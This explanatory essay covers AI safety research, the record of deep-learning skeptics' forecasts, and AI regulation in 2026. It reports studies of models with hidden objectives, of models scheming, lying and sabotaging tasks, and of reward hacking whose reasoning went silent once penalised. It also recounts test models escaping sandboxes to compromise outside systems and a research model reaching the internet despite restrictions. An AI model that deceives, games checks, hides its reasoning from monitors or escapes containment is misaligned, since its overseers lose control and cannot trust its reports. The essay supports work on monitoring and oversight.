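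Unlike that task, much of safety research has no score, and AI does worse on this kind of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong and fairly consistent opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points either way, so the model was barely distinguishable from chance.

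AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, which would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes that AI will solve AI safety in time. Making a model more capable usually means raising some score, but finding out whether it is deceiving its developers often involves questions that have no agreed score. Safety researchers can reduce this gap by turning more of their problems into measurable ones, as Anthropic did, though a measure can miss what matters.

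Speed and safety also conflict in human review, which has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. An automated Claude reviewer also checks every change, and The Next Web reports that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. That is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds. A company in a hurry has an obvious reason to remove the human reviewers, who are also the people best placed to notice if an AI builds something it shouldn't.

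The worry grows if AI systems design their successors. According to The Decoder, Anthropic warns in a report on this subject that rare faults in the models' aims could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control the systems. The company is least certain about whether anyone can solve alignment in that situation. It would like the world to have a verifiable way to pause, which would give people time that no technical method can provide.

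### Looking for hidden aims

Interpretability is the most direct way to learn what objectives a network has, because it examines the network's internal activity and doesn't rely on the network's descriptions of itself. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring system used in its training would reward, including behavior the system was known to reward by mistake. Then they asked four teams, who didn't know about this objective, to find out what was wrong with the model.

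Three of the four teams found the aim that researchers had planted in the model. They could use the weights and the training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that each tend to respond to one concept. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. This is a good argument for giving outside auditors access to weights and training data. But the auditors knew there was something to find, and an aim that arises by accident may leave fewer traces in the training data than a planted one. An auditor who finds nothing also can't tell whether the model has no hidden aim or the audit missed it.

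Tests of dangerous abilities are more mature. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such tests led the company to place GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, making it the first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The tests worked, since the company knew this before release and strengthened its safeguards.

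Capability tests have also gone badly wrong. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to target it, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the tests themselves created the danger. Laboratories can't avoid this risk entirely, because a test that holds a model back may underestimate its abilities.

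Training for good conduct goes beyond detecting a model's aims and tries to change them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against deception before acting. In situations unlike those used in training, its rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

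That is a thirtyfold improvement, but some covert actions remain, and the models' reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on it, and might not last in situations the model doesn't identify as tests. This is again the ambiguity between "be honest" and "say what the raters like", and more tests of the same kind can't resolve it if the model identifies them all as tests.

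### What a laboratory can detect and stop

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and with its assumptions stated, that an activity is acceptably safe. The aviation and nuclear industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any of the largest runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

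OpenAI had learned this eight days earlier, on September 20, 2026, when a research model that was supposed to work offline gained limited internet access through a gap in the network restrictions. The model contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

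The first assumption was false and the second turned out to be true. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
2. A person acknowledged it three minutes later.
3. The automatic shutdown failed.
4. The run continued for about two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

So the laboratory could see the problem within minutes but took hours to act on it. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It decided not to resume training that model and planned a fresh run instead. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

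After the pause ended on October 1, OpenAI adopted the safeguards described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now runs with no live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). With this system in September, the model would have stopped in under 19 minutes if the alert had taken just as long and a person had ordered the halt on acknowledging it.

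Those are real improvements, and the safety case helped the company tell exactly which assumption had failed. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order, and somebody has to notice a problem before giving it. The September model doesn't seem to have hidden what it was doing, and a model that tried to hide it would be a much harder test of the monitoring.

The episode is also evidence against a simple version of the symbolic critique. The network restrictions were explicit rules in ordinary software, the same kind of protection as a symbolic guardrail, and a capable neural network found the case they didn't cover. The online shop's refund function had the same weakness, because its proof held only if the agent had no other way to pay, and a more capable neural network is more likely to find one.

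### Are language models easier to align?

Despite these weaknesses, networks have one large advantage over symbolic systems, which is that they can interpret ordinary language. Nobody could write "does no harm" as a formal rule for the medical chatbot, and simple code couldn't apply the airline's rule about compensation either. An LLM can follow both reasonably well because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by harm and what counts as asking.

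For a long time, many people feared a machine that would follow instructions literally, with disastrous results. If asked to make the house quiet, it might lock the children out. Today's LLMs very rarely misunderstand a request that badly. A developer can explain an aim in a paragraph, with reasons and examples, and the model will usually extend it sensibly to cases the paragraph doesn't mention. If neural networks are enough for AGI, the first AGI will probably have this ability, whereas a system built on hand-written rules might not.

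But understanding what people want is different from wanting it. A skilled fraudster, for instance, understands what the victim wants. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found an example of this gap in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user insecure code without saying so. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, it gave malicious advice or said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

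So the model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it. This is alarming, because a small flaw in the training data could make a model behave badly in general. It is also a reason for hope, because if behaviour spreads this easily from a few thousand examples, good behaviour may spread too, and the o3 result suggests that it does to some extent. Good behaviour can't spread this way in an expert system, because a rule never generalises to anything its author left out.

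The other advantage is that reasoning models write out their thinking, usually in English, before they answer. This "chain of thought" lets a person or another AI look for signs of trouble before the model acts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists more of this monitoring among the company's responses to the summer's incidents. The monitoring helps only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the answer.

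A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in a scoring system on nearly every question, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

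Those models are old now, and the hints were easy to use without thinking about them, but a model can't plan long, complicated sabotage without working through the steps somewhere. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one LLM read the reasoning of a stronger one that was learning to program. The monitor caught far more cheating this way than by looking at the actions alone, partly because the stronger model would write plainly that it was going to fudge the tests.

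The developers then penalised the model for such thoughts. This reduced the cheating at first, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it, which left the developers worse off than before. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a later OpenAI study by Guan and colleagues, is more encouraging. It found that models which reason for longer are generally easier to monitor, and that ordinary reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time had done little to make their reasoning less readable.

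Readable reasoning is therefore worth protecting, though nobody should treat it as a full record of what a network is doing. To protect it, developers have to avoid rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself, even when they dislike what they read, and they may have to reject a faster design that doesn't reason in words.

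## How much should the critics' record change confidence in skeptical arguments about risk?

Some people take comfort from the critique of deep learning, reasoning that if neural networks can't reach AGI, AI can't do anything terrible for a long time. In late 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton accused AI skeptics of offering this comfort, using Marcus as his main example. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he had never held such a view. Newton had already partly conceded this, writing that Marcus doesn't quite call AI fake but that his arguments help people who do.

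Written out in full, the comforting argument has three premises:

1. **Barrier premise:** current methods cannot reach AGI.
2. **Distance premise:** the missing ingredient is far off.
3. **Threshold premise:** only AGI could cause a catastrophe.

It follows that no AI catastrophe is near. The barrier premise is broader than the new-ideas claim, because the missing ingredient doesn't have to be symbolic.

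Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion, but someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% confident that all three are true. The conclusion could still be true if a premise is false, since AGI might arrive soon and cause no disaster. Refuting the argument would therefore remove a reason for comfort, but it wouldn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

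### Who accepts which premises?

Marcus accepts the barrier and distance premises but rejects the threshold premise. In his reply to Newton, he called it a trap to think that a stupid AI can't be dangerous. He said he would bet a lot that LLMs were running into diminishing returns, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason enough to start preparing immediately, because a global treaty can take a decade. In September 2026, he still wrote that superintelligence hadn't arrived but presumably would. Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, also wants outside intervention.

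Yann LeCun comes much closer to the comforting argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, so he doesn't object to neural networks as such. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a start-up, AMI Labs. These models predict how a physical environment will change in response to an action. In an October talk in Seoul, reported in 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he argued that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still can't do household chores that a ten-year-old manages without training.

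LeCun has two separate reasons for thinking the risk is low. The first, which is close to the threshold premise, is that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that AI improves too gradually for a superhuman system to appear suddenly. He said this on the same visit, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). The second is that engineers can keep AI under control, whatever its abilities. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he considers incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents totally preventable, because the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

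He may well be right about the sandboxes, but a preventable accident can still happen if the companies with the most capable models don't take the necessary precautions. LeCun's position on how far off advanced AI is is also awkward, because he expects world models to bring the next breakthrough and runs a company that is trying to build them.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has long argued that AI is harder than its builders expect. In a Toronto debate in June 2023, she and LeCun opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. She treated extinction as speculative, unlike the harms AI already causes. The debate predates reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to what she would say about 2026 systems.

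Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slow change without relying on a technical barrier to AI progress. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that organisations adopt even very capable inventions slowly. Taylor quotes their forecast that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow", on a scale of decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to build defences against accidents and misuse, which can happen without AGI.

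| Skeptic | Barrier | Distance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| LeCun | Accepts for LLMs | Unclear, since he is building the missing piece | Largely accepts, and thinks engineers can control AI anyway |
| Mitchell (2023) | Largely accepts | Largely accepts | Partly accepts: doubts extinction, takes present harms seriously |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Don't rely on it | Expect slow adoption instead | Reject for accidents and misuse |

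### What each kind of prediction tests

A failed prediction counts against a premise only if the premise gave some reason to expect it to succeed.

| Prediction | Barrier | Distance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will fail a given benchmark | Weaker if AI passes | Weaker if AI passes | Untouched |
| No AGI by a given year | Slightly stronger if true | Slightly stronger if true | Untouched |
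| AI companies will run out of money | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| AI short of AGI won't gain a dangerous ability | Untouched | Untouched | Weaker if it does |

When AI passes a benchmark that a skeptic thought was out of reach, the claim that deep learning faces a fundamental barrier becomes less plausible. Whatever deep learning still lacks may also be found sooner than expected, since the skeptic has misjudged the difficulty of one task and researchers have a better tool to search with. But the result is not evidence of how much damage a system short of AGI could do.

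Financial forecasts do not test any of the three. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 LeCun warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raised their prices. A correct bubble forecast is no better evidence here than in Marcus's case. A crash might delay AGI by cutting spending on data centres, but the obstacle would then be money rather than the limits of neural networks.

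Testing the threshold premise requires evidence about danger. At the end of 2024, OpenAI rated its models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median participant in a survey gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise to "high" within a year, and it did. A model could qualify as "high" by giving people with only basic training meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. A model that does this is evidence against the threshold premise.

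Miles Brundage, Marcus's opponent in the bet, predicted that 2025 would bring AI capable of causing hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Taylor marks this "likely false" because there was no strong sign that it had happened. The higher weapons rating makes that verdict debatable. A year without a disaster also doesn't prove much, because even with a 5% annual risk, 95% of years would pass without one.

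### Five failed predictions

Bayes' rule shows how far a record of failures should lower someone's confidence in the barrier. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the barrier exists) / P(evidence if it doesn't)

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that there is a barrier. A skeptic then predicts five times that AI won't manage a certain task by a certain date, and is wrong each time. Each wrong prediction is twice as likely if there is no barrier. All these numbers are invented.

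If the five failures are independent, each one halves the odds:

1 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/32

Odds of 1 to 32 are a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. But suppose all five tasks were hard mathematics problems, and one new training method solved them all. After the first success, a reader should have expected the other four whether or not a barrier exists. The five failed predictions then count as one piece of evidence, so the odds fall only to 1 to 2, and confidence in the barrier is about 33%.

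Most real cases lie somewhere between:

| Independent pieces of evidence | Confidence in the barrier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 3% |

Two people can agree on every fact in a skeptic's record and still disagree widely about how much it should change their confidence in the skeptic's arguments about risk, because one judges the record by breakthroughs and the other by benchmarks.

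Correct predictions move the odds much less than failed ones. Suppose each prediction has a 5% chance of failing if the barrier exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which keeps the ratio at two. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it takes about thirteen to offset one failure. A percentage of correct claims, like the one in Goldblatt's analysis of Marcus, does not show this difference.

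### How scoring goes wrong

The choice of claims can decide the result. Imagine that the skeptic in the example had made 65 predictions, of which the five failures are the ones that opponents like to quote. With all 65 included, and all treated as independent, the odds are

(1/2)⁵ × (0.95/0.90)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.8

That leaves confidence in the barrier at 44%, only slightly below the starting point, because a skeptic who makes 65 such predictions should expect about three failures if the barrier exists and six or seven if it doesn't, and five is in between. The skeptic's supporters can mislead just as badly by quoting only the successes.

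Vague wording makes some claims impossible to score. Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 had trouble with causality, physical reasoning and mathematics. In his reply to Newton, Marcus said that newer models got the published examples right but that nobody had "remotely robustly solved" any of these weaknesses. He had a fair point, since a model can learn an example without learning the general skill. But unless critics state what error rate counts as "robustly" solved, they could say the same about any system that ever makes a mistake.

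Definitions also change between forecasts. The *AI 2027* team, which wrote a scenario of very rapid progress, originally gave a rough median of 2028 for a "superhuman coder", which does any coding task as well as the best engineer but faster and cheaper. Eli Lifland, a member of that team, later gave May 2031 for an "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one. The change of definition could explain some of the apparent three-year delay. The update moved the project's dates slightly earlier.

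Even a careful survey can mislead its readers. The Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked its panelists what share of the panel would later say each scenario had come closest to the truth. Its report originally presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that these are different, since someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

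It is also easy to be right by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. A skeptic who predicts each January that AGI won't arrive that year will be right every year until it does. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. It adds that predicting nothing unusual would score well and mean little. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change.

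### The optimists and the people raising the alarm

People who expect a lot from AI do badly on the same test. Taylor's list has twelve graded forecasts about 2025. Marcus's was correct, another was partly correct, and the other ten were wrong to some degree. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and only Taylor's own underestimated it. Taylor calls the list a convenience sample, so the proportions mean little.

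Elon Musk's first forecast for superhuman AI failed, and he has since made another with a later date. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) complains in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk just moved the date. The predicted wait did shrink, from about 20 months to 16, over the 28 months between the two forecasts. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach zero about nine years after the second forecast.

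Other optimistic forecasts came true, or nearly so, but later than predicted. One person on Taylor's list expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2%, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2. The State of AI Report finds that its own misses have mostly been of this kind. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. It recorded a miss a year later, but spending has since reached that level.

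A larger and fairer test is the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI scored. Half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
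| Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a good record, and it doesn't fit the view that the participants were carried away by hype. Their forecasts were close on most benchmarks, too low on cybersecurity, and too low by almost half on revenue. But participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those with longer timelines; people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean.

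The revenue result is more relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption than to the barrier. Revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year, which is some evidence against their theory, though $30 billion is still only about 0.1% of US GDP.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, set ten milestones for 2026 in five areas, giving the five easier ones an 80% chance each and the five harder ones 20% each. Planned Obsolescence (2026), where she publishes her forecasts, scored the milestones in mid-August. AI had clearly managed two, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a simple visual novel, and arguably a publishable mathematical result, although some readers doubted that an AI could write the paper. It was still far from planning a wedding for 100 guests.

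If Cotra's probabilities were right, she should have expected five successes by December and about three by mid-August. She had about four by then, which fits her impression that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. One extra success is weak evidence, and she warns that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Several people whose views she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were too bullish.

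### Have experts underestimated AI?

On measured abilities, the answer for panels of experts and superforecasters is mostly yes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. Four of the questions that have come due were about AI benchmarks or contests:

| What AI achieved | Chance experts gave | Chance superforecasters gave |
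|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvements in LLMs lay behind all four outcomes. Treated as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would raise that to about 65, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent. We discount Marcus's five failures because they are related, so we have to discount the superforecasters' errors for the same reason.

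In the same tournament, these people expected far too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Newer panels have made the same kind of mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Assuming a constant annual probability over fifteen years, that is about 6% for the first year, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came within ten months of the report. The result is consistent with the 60% forecast but suggests that the experts expected a longer wait.

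In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of 15 very hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. It solved five problems, while each of the best earlier models had solved one. Because the set was so small, solving four more problems was enough to make the forecast look five years off.

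The usual forecasting panels have underestimated what AI can do on tests, while the individuals who made the boldest predictions have been too confident about AGI and AI replacing workers.

### How far to move

The critics' failures since 2022 provide perhaps two independent pieces of evidence against the barrier. The first is that AI learned to solve very hard problems with checkable answers, from olympiad questions to famous conjectures. The second is that it learned to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The critics were right to warn about invented facts, but this is a reliability problem and only weak evidence for a barrier.

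The table applies this to a reader who started at even odds. The AGI column uses the same invented inputs as before, a 15% chance by 2032 with a barrier and 70% without one. The last column draws on median expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For 2050, the median was 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

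| Pieces of evidence against the barrier | Confidence in the barrier | AGI by 2032 | Catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 42.5% | 3.0% |
| One | 33% | 52% | 3.7% |
| Two | 20% | 59% | 4.2% |
| Five | 3% | 68% | 4.9% |

The critics' record justifies a real shift towards earlier dates, in this example raising the chance of AGI by 2032 from 42.5% to 59%. The optimists' missed deadlines are a reason to stay well short of certainty. A more committed skeptic should move less. Someone who began 95% confident in the barrier would still be 83% confident after the same two pieces of evidence, and would raise their chance of AGI by 2032 from 18% to 25%.

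The catastrophe figure rises by just over one percentage point, and even that is probably too much, because the calculation treats the absence of a barrier as a guarantee of rapid progress by 2030. Such progress would require AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risks.

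Risk depends much more on the threshold premise, and how well that premise holds depends on the size of the disaster. For the loss of a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI remains a capable assistant and 1% if progress is rapid, so these experts think the risk depends mostly on whether AI becomes very advanced. For an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave 62% by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, without assuming rapid progress. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes. Someone who still believes firmly in the barrier has good reason to expect AGI later, but very little reason to expect that a disaster on this smaller scale won't happen first.

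## Which safety measures are worth taking whichever side is right?

People who disagree about AGI may still want many of the same precautions. A power company needs software without exploitable flaws whether the attacker is a criminal with a mediocre LLM or something far more capable. The table compares seven measures under three of the views in this dispute.

| Measure | If the new-ideas claim is right | If the hybrid claim is right | If networks suffice |
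|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Useful for many years, since flawed systems stay in use | Useful, and can show which component failed | Useful, but leaves less time to act on the lessons |
| Independent audits | Useful as checks on products | Useful, and easier for the symbolic parts | Vital, but auditors need the weights and training data |
| Liability | Works well for ordinary harms | Works well for ordinary harms | Too weak for the largest disasters |
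| Approval before release | Useful for products with many users | Useful, and reviewers could ask for proofs about some parts | Too late for dangers inside the laboratory |
| Provably correct software for critical infrastructure | Useful against today's attackers | Useful, and hybrids could run on it | Most valuable, since attackers get better quickly |
| Research on other architectures | Could end the delay | Could make systems easier to check | Probably too slow to affect the first AGI |
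| Limits on capability | Cheap while no system comes near the limit, but could miss a new paradigm | Useful only if the limit covers the whole hybrid | Most valuable, and most expensive |

Incident reporting is the easiest choice because it costs little and works for any architecture. Liability is less dependable because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most 5% of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful.

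Provably correct software is attractive under all three views, and AI has changed the case for it. Capable models find flaws faster, as they did in PHP, but they also write formal proofs, which used to require scarce experts. An engineer could prove, for example, that a water plant's control program never opens a valve without a valid password.

### What Marcus proposes

In May 2023 Marcus sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing where both men asked politicians to consider regulation. In slides from the same month, Marcus, in *A very very brief history of AI so far*, called for an AI agency in each country, an international agency, approval before widespread deployment, government-backed audits afterwards, and a role for scientists throughout. His written answers to senators, Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, explain how approval would work, with the US Food and Drug Administration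 as the model:

1. A company that wants to deploy a system on a small scale for research does little more than register it.
2. Before a large-scale release, the company submits a safety case.
3. Outside experts evaluate the system, and can demand more data or further safeguards.
4. After release, auditors look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation.
5. Licences and watermarks let investigators trace harm to the company responsible, which would also be liable for some harms it causes indirectly, such as cybercrime by people using its tools.

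None of this depends on whether neural networks can reach AGI. Marcus's position had changed little by June 2026. In *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, he welcomed a new executive order that encouraged companies to test models before release, but objected that it was voluntary and mainly about cybersecurity. States could sue over other harms, but only after they had happened. He still wanted the government to review any model intended for massive deployment before its release, considering all known risks. On September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, Marcus called self-regulation "not enough", according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

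Marcus is also open to a slowdown. In a June post on X, Marcus (2026) wrote that pausing or slowing down "is a choice", and that he strongly believed the leading laboratories' refusal would eventually cause tremendous harm. A claim that he called for a pause on generative AI at a New York City Council hearing on October 5 is unconfirmed. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) and *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (ABC News, 2026) name three former laboratory researchers and staff from four companies as witnesses, but not Marcus.

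### What people worried about superintelligence want

At that hearing, Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of a takeover at roughly one in three. Like Marcus, people with these fears ask for outside enforcement, but they also want to control what companies build.

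The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September that laboratories couldn't safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce.

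The practical difference is what triggers scrutiny. Marcus's 2023 scheme applies the most scrutiny to systems with many users. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September was a research system with no public users, so it might have needed only registration. A rule triggered by capability could have covered it during training. But that rule would have done nothing about Polymarket's invented news, which came from a feature that was dangerous mainly because people relied on it. A regulator that wants to prevent both kinds of harm needs to use both capability and number of users as triggers.

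### What exists in late 2026

American states have mostly started with the cheaper measures. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the California and New York laws below, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audits. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) is the source for the details of the White House Accord.

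| Law or agreement | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law |
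| White House Accord | Voluntary; companies signed on September 29, 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies by December 31 |

New York State's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the maximum fine for a first violation is only $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. ABC News reports that the New York City council is considering going further by requiring third-party approval for AI systems used in the city and giving whistleblowers a share of the fines.

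In practice, the federal government requires approval before release, though no law does. Lawfare notes that the June executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its models Fable and Mythos. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The left-leaning Center for American Progress also complains that it is equivalent to a licensing regime, run in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

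Marcus, too, thought the Commerce order was arbitrary. By his account, the government panicked when it learned that users could get around Fable's safeguards, as they can with essentially every LLM. His own proposal instead requires a public standard that a company can read before it submits a model.

That would also take a competent agency. The order assigns the testing to three bodies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Brennan Center points out that the administration has cut that agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

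#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Audits have advanced furthest through private agreements. Anthropic said in September that it would give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators are to monitor how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In October it gave six METR employees this access, as it describes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has since made agreements with METR and three other groups.

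METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early test of how well this works. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its own conclusions depended on that evidence.

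This is much better than a company's own claims about itself, because a skilled outsider has seen the evidence. But the public still has to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A government auditor with a legal duty of secrecy could give a second opinion without revealing anything to competitors.

### A decision with invented costs

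At the New York hearing, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. That is nearly right for cheap precautions, but the probability matters a great deal for expensive ones.

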